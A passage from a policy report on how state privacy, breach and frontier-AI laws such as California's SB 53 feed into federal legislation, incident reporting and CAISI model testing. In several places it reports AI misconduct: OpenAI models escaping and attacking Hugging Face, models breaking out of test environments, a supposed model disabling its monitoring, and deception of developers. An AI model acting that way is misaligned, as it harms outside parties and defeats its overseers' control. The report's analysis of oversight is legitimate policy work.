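They do not have to do so yet, because CISA has not finished the rule that puts the act into effect. The law firm Wiley's *CISA Reopens Comment Opportunity on Cyber Incident Reporting Requirements* (2026) explains that Congress wanted a final rule by about autumn 2025. Fein, Skeath and Leslie's *CISA Town Halls Signal Key Cyber Rule Changes Ahead* (2026) reports that the agency was still gathering views on the proposal in June 2026, more than two years after publishing it. In July, Nextgov's *CISA expects to finalize key cyber reporting rule by September* (2026) reported a new target of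 September, but Bright Defense's *CISA Advances CIRCIA Reporting Rule Toward 2026 Deadline* (2026) described the rule as unfinished on 21 September.

Frontier AI is more like these sectors than like the whole economy. It has few companies and an obvious connection to national security, so Congress might pass an incident-reporting law for it more easily than a general breach law. Even then, judging by CIRCIA, the first reports could be years away.

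### Consumer privacy: many state laws, no federal one

Breach laws apply after something has gone wrong, while consumer privacy laws govern how companies collect and use data. California passed the first broad consumer privacy law, the California Consumer Privacy Act, on 28 June 2018. Its text appears in the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1121* (2018). The act lets people find out what a business has collected about them, have it deleted, stop its sale, and sue over some data breaches. California later added a dedicated privacy agency.

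Most other states chose a lighter version that Virginia enacted in 2021, which grants similar rights but lets only the attorney general enforce the law. Kentucky adopted a law of this kind in 2024. By June 2026, supporters of a federal law counted 22 states with privacy laws, according to IANS's *US privacy bill triggers clash over AI and data* (2026).

Privacy rights usually depend on where a person lives, so comparing states with such different laws could have given researchers good evidence. But it is much easier to tell whether companies can operate under a law than whether it protects people, because nobody counts privacy violations the way the FTC counts identity-theft complaints. Kesari says good data on violations is still scarce.

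Two serious attempts at a federal law failed. The American Data Privacy and Protection Act of 2022 had support from both parties in the House, but Senator Maria Cantwell objected to the obstacles it created for private lawsuits, such as requiring people to notify their state attorney general and the FTC before suing. The bill then stalled, according to The Verge Today's *Lawmakers unveil bipartisan comprehensive digital american privacy rights act bill*.

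Cantwell and Representative Cathy McMorris Rodgers, a Republican, proposed the American Privacy Rights Act in April 2024. It would have replaced differing state laws and let individuals sue more easily. It failed too. Biometric Update's *US House committee signals comprehensive privacy push next spring* identifies state preemption and enforcement as the issues on which such compromises tend to fail.

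State results could inform that argument only slightly. Kesari estimates that letting consumers sue reduced identity-theft reports by 3.4 percent, which suggests that lawsuits over breaches have a small effect. This is weak evidence about the effect of lawsuits over the sale of data, and no evidence about whether Congress should let California go further than Kentucky.

### Where federal privacy legislation stands in late 2026

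The main proposal in 2026 is the SECURE Data Act. Representative John Joyce, a Pennsylvania Republican, introduced it on 22 April after more than a year of work by a Republican group (Zweifel-Keegan and Botero, 2026, *SECURE Data Act*). Before the bill's release, PYMNTS reported, citing Politico, that the draft closely followed Kentucky's law.

Congress was therefore modeling its bill on state laws, but mainly the less strict ones. IAPP's *US Republicans introduce latest comprehensive privacy legislation* says the bill combines rights common in state laws but leaves out private lawsuits, required risk assessments and a universal way to opt out. The law firm Hunton's *House Republicans Introduce Comprehensive Federal Privacy Bill* adds that states could enforce the federal law but could not keep their own comprehensive privacy laws, and that companies would get at least 45 days to correct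 an alleged violation.

At a House hearing on 3 June, the head of Kentucky's Chamber of Commerce told lawmakers, "The model is proven." Kentucky's law had been in force for five months, which is enough time to show that businesses can comply but hardly enough to show that consumers are better off. A business group may care most about compliance.

Opponents want a federal floor instead of a ceiling. Maui Now's *Hawaiʻi OCP opposes federal act* (2026) reports that Hawaii's consumer protection office warned the bill's ceiling would stop the state from responding to new technology. Representative Frank Pallone, who led the 2022 bill, said in Bloomberg Government's *Data Privacy Bill to Replace State Laws Floated by House GOP* that the new bill "protects corporations and their bottom line". Kerry (2026), in *Springtime in Washington means it's time for another round*, thinks the bill deepens the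 old divisions and makes a bipartisan agreement harder.

No general privacy bill appears to have become law by early December. Captain Compliance's *Federal privacy legislation in 2026* (2026) counted 49 federal privacy bills by September, and any that do not pass before the new Congress meets in January will lapse. Congress has also been considering rewriting the financial privacy law, according to PYMNTS's *Congress Considers Overhaul of Federal Financial Privacy Law, But There’s a Catch* (2026). It may therefore again act on one sector before passing a general law.

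### Did Congress ignore the evidence, or not need it?

Congress cannot fairly be accused of ignoring evidence from the states in the years when it was most likely to act. No one had estimated the laws' effect in 2005, the first draft in 2008 found no significant effect, and nearly every state had a law by the time the 6.1 percent estimate appeared in 2011. Congress has also had contact with state experience. The witnesses at the June hearing included a former head of privacy enforcement in Texas, according to Roll Call's *Consent questions raised at data privacy bill hearing* (2026). Kesari's results do, however, identify provisions that seem to work better than basic notice, and a federal floor could extend them to every state.

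The other reading is that states settled the matter well enough without Congress. This is mostly right for breach notification, since everyone in the country now has a right to a notice. But people in Alabama got that right fifteen years after Californians, and states still differ on whether a breach must also be reported to a regulator.

Neither reading fits consumer privacy well. By the supporters' count, 28 states still have no broad privacy law, so the states have not settled the matter. Congress also had little evidence about whether these laws protect anyone, so it cannot have ignored much. The federal bills failed over who may sue and whether states may pass stricter laws, and better evidence of the laws' effects would not have resolved either dispute.

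Good state evidence is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for a national law. Congress created the chemical inventory without knowing whether disclosure reduced pollution, and it passed no general breach law despite years of studies across the country. Frontier AI could easily follow the same course as breach notification. State laws already cover the large developers, so a federal copy of SB 53 would add little except a single set of forms. Congress would have a stronger reason to act if it wanted to use powers that states lack, go further than they have, or stop them from going further. A clear result from Cal OES might help Congress with the first two, but not with deciding how much freedom to leave the states.

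## How state evidence reaches Congress and federal agencies

Congress can use a result from California only if someone sends it to Washington or publishes it. SB 53 allows state officials to pass on what developers report but rarely requires them to. In 2026, federal lawmakers took a good deal of legal text from the states but, judging by their public statements, learned about dangerous AI behavior mainly from companies, experts and the news.

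### The routes to Washington

The most direct route is a clause that lets Cal OES or California's attorney general send incident reports to "the federal government". In Counsel Stack's copy of the statute, the clause names no agency and sets no deadline. A report could go to the FBI, the Commerce Department or arguably a congressional committee, and neither state office has to announce that it sent one. Outsiders can't tell whether either office has sent any, since there is no public count even of the reports Cal OES has received. News of the break-in at Hugging Face probably did not reach the federal government this way, because Cal OES decided that OpenAI had no duty to report it. The FBI heard about it from Hugging Face.

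In an emergency, a developer must notify an authority within 24 hours. That authority could be federal, so the report can bypass the state agency.

The yearly summaries have not yet provided any evidence, since the first is due in January 2027. The law does not name Congress as a recipient.

SB 53 lets Cal OES accept an equivalent federal reporting rule in place of the state's, and even a guidance document can qualify. A developer that chooses to follow the federal rule and then breaks it also violates California law. Congress has passed no incident-reporting law for frontier AI, so Cal OES has had no such statute to accept. If Cal OES ever accepts a federal rule, California could stop receiving incident reports, because the rule need not require developers to send the state copies.

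People also carry knowledge when they change jobs, but few of the known moves have been to Washington. Six contributors to the Carnegie Endowment report by Ziosi and colleagues have since changed jobs, but none moved to Congress or a federal agency. In the most useful official testimony of the year, a Cal OES deputy director explained to the California Assembly, rather than Congress, why the break-in fell outside the law.

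Some members of Congress have their own sources in California. Schiff (2026), in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, describes four years of learning from experts, companies and researchers, many of them in California, which he represents in the Senate.

Most of the evidence has reached Congress and federal agencies through public documents. Anyone can read the state statutes, the companies' frameworks, and OpenAI's account of the break-in. Within two days of that account, House members had unveiled a bill to let the government shut down or restrict risky models, as Baeza Garcia (2026) reported in *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, dates a wider shift in the federal debate to April, when Anthropic announced its Mythos model. Congress did not learn of the break-in or the Mythos announcement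 through a state reporting system.

### What anonymizing removes

Confidentiality protects security details and encourages candor, since a company that expects publicity may write as little as it can. But with so few developers covered, removing their names does not hide them. A summary that mentions only that the developer releases its model weights openly could reduce half a dozen candidates to one.

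Statisticians often deal with this problem by withholding any figure to which fewer than three organizations contributed. (If only two did, each could subtract its own number and learn the other's.) SB 53 doesn't prescribe such a rule, but Cal OES could reasonably adopt one. Suppose six developers reported nine incidents in a year:

| Kind of incident | Incidents | Developers reporting | What the summary would show |
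|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of control | 5 | 3 | 5 |
| Deception of the developer | 3 | 2 | Withheld |
| Theft of model weights | 1 | 1 | Withheld |

Congress would learn about the losses of control but not about the theft of a frontier model. Combining several years of reports would help, but the information would be older. If each of the six developers had an independent one in five chance of reporting a theft in any year, the number of thefts could be published in about 10 percent of years. A three-year total could be published about 63 percent of the time.

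The sharing clause covers the original reports, so federal officials don't need to rely on the summary alone. Cal OES could publish a cautious summary and send a full version to an agency that can protect it. Congressional committees could then ask that agency for a closed briefing.

### What the federal bills took from the states

In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft of the Great American AI Act. *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026), from Trahan's office, says the draft would turn the leading state rules on transparency, audits and whistleblower protection into national ones. In Bloomberg Government's *America Needs One National Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, the sponsors credited California, New York and Illinois with "serious work" but argued that AI risks cross state lines.

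Seven weeks later, they introduced the core of the draft as the FRONTIER Act. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists it as pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee. According to Targeted News Service, Trahan released a summary of a revised version on 19 November, which did not have Obernolte as a formal sponsor.

Two newer proposals are the MONITOR Act, which Senator Adam Schiff introduced on 3 December, and the SAFE AI Act, a bipartisan discussion draft from Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) report in *The strongest AI bills yet* that all three proposals would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, and that none would override stronger state laws.

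The table compares their main clauses with state law. The FRONTIER Act clauses come from the July text (U.S. House of Representatives, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026), and the revision may have changed some of them.

| Federal clause | Bill | Nearest state law | Relation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety framework; justify material changes within 30 days | FRONTIER | All three states | Copied |
| Report incidents within 72 hours of reasonable belief | FRONTIER | New York | Copied |
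| Undergo a yearly audit of compliance with the framework | FRONTIER | Illinois, from 2028 | Copied |
| Report stolen weights and loss of control even if nobody is hurt | FRONTIER | All three states require an injury | Corrects a known failure |
| Meet federal minimum requirements for frameworks | FRONTIER | States cannot reject a weak framework | Corrects a known weakness |
| Fine smaller frontier developers too | FRONTIER | State fines reach only large ones | Corrects a known weakness |
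| Have a licensed outside body judge whether safeguards are adequate | FRONTIER, for the largest developers | California's voluntary SB 813 | Similar design, made mandatory |
| Get approval before releasing an advanced model | MONITOR | None; New York dropped a ban on risky releases | New |
| Admit government evaluators into the company | SAFE | None in force | New |
| Keep growth in capabilities within set limits | SAFE | None in force | New |
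| Pay for harm from a model's unintended actions against others | SAFE | None of the three frontier laws | New |

The July FRONTIER text copies SB 53's clause on deceptive models almost word for word, but changes the threshold for a large developer from $500 million in yearly revenue to more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years. A developer with $100 million in revenue and $2 billion in AI spending would avoid California's heaviest duties but not the federal ones. New York's original bill also had a spending test, which the state dropped.

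The maximum penalty would be $1 million per violation, as in California, but each day would count as a separate violation, so a report ten days late could cost $10 million.

The bill also copies some of SB 53's faults. Its yearly report to Congress would be anonymized and aggregated, with an extra exclusion for companies' "risk-prevention mechanisms". A developer could still justify a revised framework in general terms without listing the promises it had weakened. The computing threshold stays at 10^26 operations, and the new regulator could only raise it, which is the wrong direction if smaller models are becoming more capable. California's AB 1 would lower the state's threshold to 10^25. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan lists no whistleblower protections in the July bill, although the June draft had them.

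According to that summary, the July version would have stopped states from imposing new duties on transparency, audits and incident reporting, with SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 among its targets. Congress would have adopted the states' rules while ending most of the state experiments that could show whether those rules worked. The three December proposals would let those experiments continue.

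### Copying a law before it has results

A legislature can copy a clause because it worked elsewhere, or because it has already been drafted and won votes. Only the first reason involves learning from an experiment, and it can be ruled out if the legislature copied the clause before there were any results.

Illinois's governor signed SB 315 on 6 July. The FRONTIER Act, introduced 17 days later, includes a very similar audit. Under both, the auditor reports whether the company "substantially complied" with its framework, and neither the auditor nor the company may have a financial interest in the other. Illinois's first audits are not due until 2028, so Congress cannot have learned from Illinois that audits work. The federal government may get results sooner. Hashim and colleagues report that a White House body called the SI Force has given frontier developers until 31 December 2026 to hire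 external safety auditors.

The bill's drafters widened the incident definition without waiting for an official finding that California's had failed. The bill's text carries a printing date of 22 July, and Cal OES did not announce its view that the break-in fell below the threshold until 10 August. The drafters may have been reacting to the break-in itself, which OpenAI had described on 21 July, or returning to an older idea, since California's legislators had considered a broader definition before limiting it to actual harm.

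The SAFE AI Act came late enough to draw on that finding. Its sponsors released an outline on 19 November that includes a duty to report incidents. In the accompanying press release, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026), Jacobs cites models that "break out of test environments and hack other companies' systems", and Beyer cites recent incidents and experts' warnings. Neither mentions a state's experience with incident reports. The drafters may still have considered it, since press releases are short and drafters talk to state officials in private. Better evidence of state influence would be a committee report that cited events in California to explain why a clause was kept or dropped.

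Some federal and state ideas have developed at the same time. On 18 November, a day before the SAFE outline appeared, a California agency recommended that the state be able to cap companies' use of AI to build more powerful AI. The SAFE draft would let federal officials limit how fast AI capabilities grow. Neither government had tried such a limit, so they had no results to share with each other.

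Copying state text still has some value, because companies already know what a framework has to contain and lawyers have had a year to find the ambiguities. Clauses with no state precedent are riskier, because nobody knows how long a licensing decision would take or whether government evaluators could keep up with a company's internal releases. Most of the SAFE draft's measures would take effect only after 18 months, so a state or federal agency would have time to run trials if it started at once.

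### What federal testers see for themselves

Federal officials also learn about frontier models directly, through the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). According to CSIS, CAISI had agreements by June 2026 to evaluate the capabilities and national security consequences of models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before their release. Hashim and colleagues say that the administration has since gone further, and that MONITOR's approval requirement would in effect formalize the administration's current approach.

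CAISI's ability to test models makes state reports redundant for some questions. If Congress wants to know whether a new model can find software vulnerabilities, a CAISI test will be far more useful than a company's paragraph in a transparency report.

Testing a model before release shows what it can do under the tester's conditions. An incident report describes what the model did during months of ordinary work, whether the company's monitoring caught the incident, and how long the company took to notice. OpenAI already had an agreement with CAISI when its models attacked Hugging Face, but it didn't know they had escaped until Hugging Face told the FBI.

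The agreements also leave gaps that state law could fill. Meta was not among the five companies on CSIS's list, but it publishes a framework and may well be a large frontier developer under SB 53. State reporting duties would also still apply to a company that left its voluntary agreement. CAISI may also struggle with the volume of work, and the Institute for Security and Technology warns that a requirement to assess models would bind only to the extent that CAISI has the staff and tools to keep up with every release.

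CAISI's position is also not very secure, because it exists by decision of the commerce secretary. The June draft would have established CAISI in law and had the secretary appoint its director, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026).

State reports could complement federal testing, but they have added little so far because California's definition of a reportable incident leaves out most of the events that testers cannot see. If California included those events, Cal OES could tell CAISI which failures to look for. For instance, if a developer reported that a model had disabled its monitoring during a coding task, CAISI could test every developer's next model for the same behavior.

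### Changes that would make state reports useful nationally

**A shared form.** The July FRONTIER text covers much the same facts as California's short report but lets the regulator add questions. The most useful additions would be who discovered the event, how long it had been going on, what caused it and what the company changed afterward. If these added 25 hours per report and developers reported 40 events a year, the industry would spend an extra 1,000 hours annually, about half of one employee's year. The larger drawback of a shared form would be rigidity, since three states and a federal office would have to agree on every revision.

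The July FRONTIER definition would cover a stolen model that nobody had misused, but not a failed attempt to build a biological weapon with a model's help. Including near misses like this failed attempt would give Congress far more evidence but also greatly increase the number of reports officials have to read. If six developers each filed 50 near misses a month and a reviewer spent two hours on each, the work would take 7,200 hours a year, or about four full-time staff. Officials could reduce this work by reading every report about weapons or stolen weights and a random tenth of the rest. Developers could send routine near misses in a monthly batch and keep the 72-hour deadline for serious events.

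Congress can add up state incident counts only if the states count the same things. But if every government adopts the same definition, a mistake in it affects all of them, as the injury requirement has shown. No state can then demonstrate that a different definition works better. The reporting form could avoid this problem by asking developers to mark which laws' definitions an event meets and how much computing went into the model. Officials could then use the same reports to count incidents under California's rules, New York's rules and a federal bill. Developers would have to do more legal analysis for each event, and would probably want protection from penalties for honest mistakes.

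The FRONTIER Act would send reports to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. Naming a recipient would solve the problem of California's vague reference to "the federal government", but *The FRONTIER Act Barely Creates Its Implementing Office* points out that the July text creates the office in a single line of its definitions and then gives it a long list of duties. The Under Secretary could charge large developers fees, but only to cover the cost of registering them, so money for reviewing incident reports would have to come from elsewhere. New York's clause charging developers for its program's operating costs is worth copying.

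A central office would also hold a record of how every major developer's safeguards had failed, which spies and criminals would want. The July bill limits access to staff who need the information, but it lets any state attorney general opt in to receive the reports. Each additional recipient makes a leak more likely. NetChoice, a technology industry group, objected in the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* that the June draft's audits and data-sharing could put trade secrets at risk.

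The opt-in is still worth having because, without it, Cal OES might no longer learn about incidents in California if it accepted the federal rule as equivalent. The July text would send copies of incident reports to the state's attorney general but not to Cal OES. New York avoids this problem by requiring copies even when a developer follows a federal rule.

California can act before Congress chooses a recipient. SB 53 already permits sharing, so Cal OES could agree with CAISI now on which reports to send, how quickly, and who may read them. California would give up some control over the information to an administration that has spent a year trying to displace laws like SB 53. The agreement could limit the use of the reports to safety research and testing, but California would have little power to enforce that limit once the reports were in Washington.
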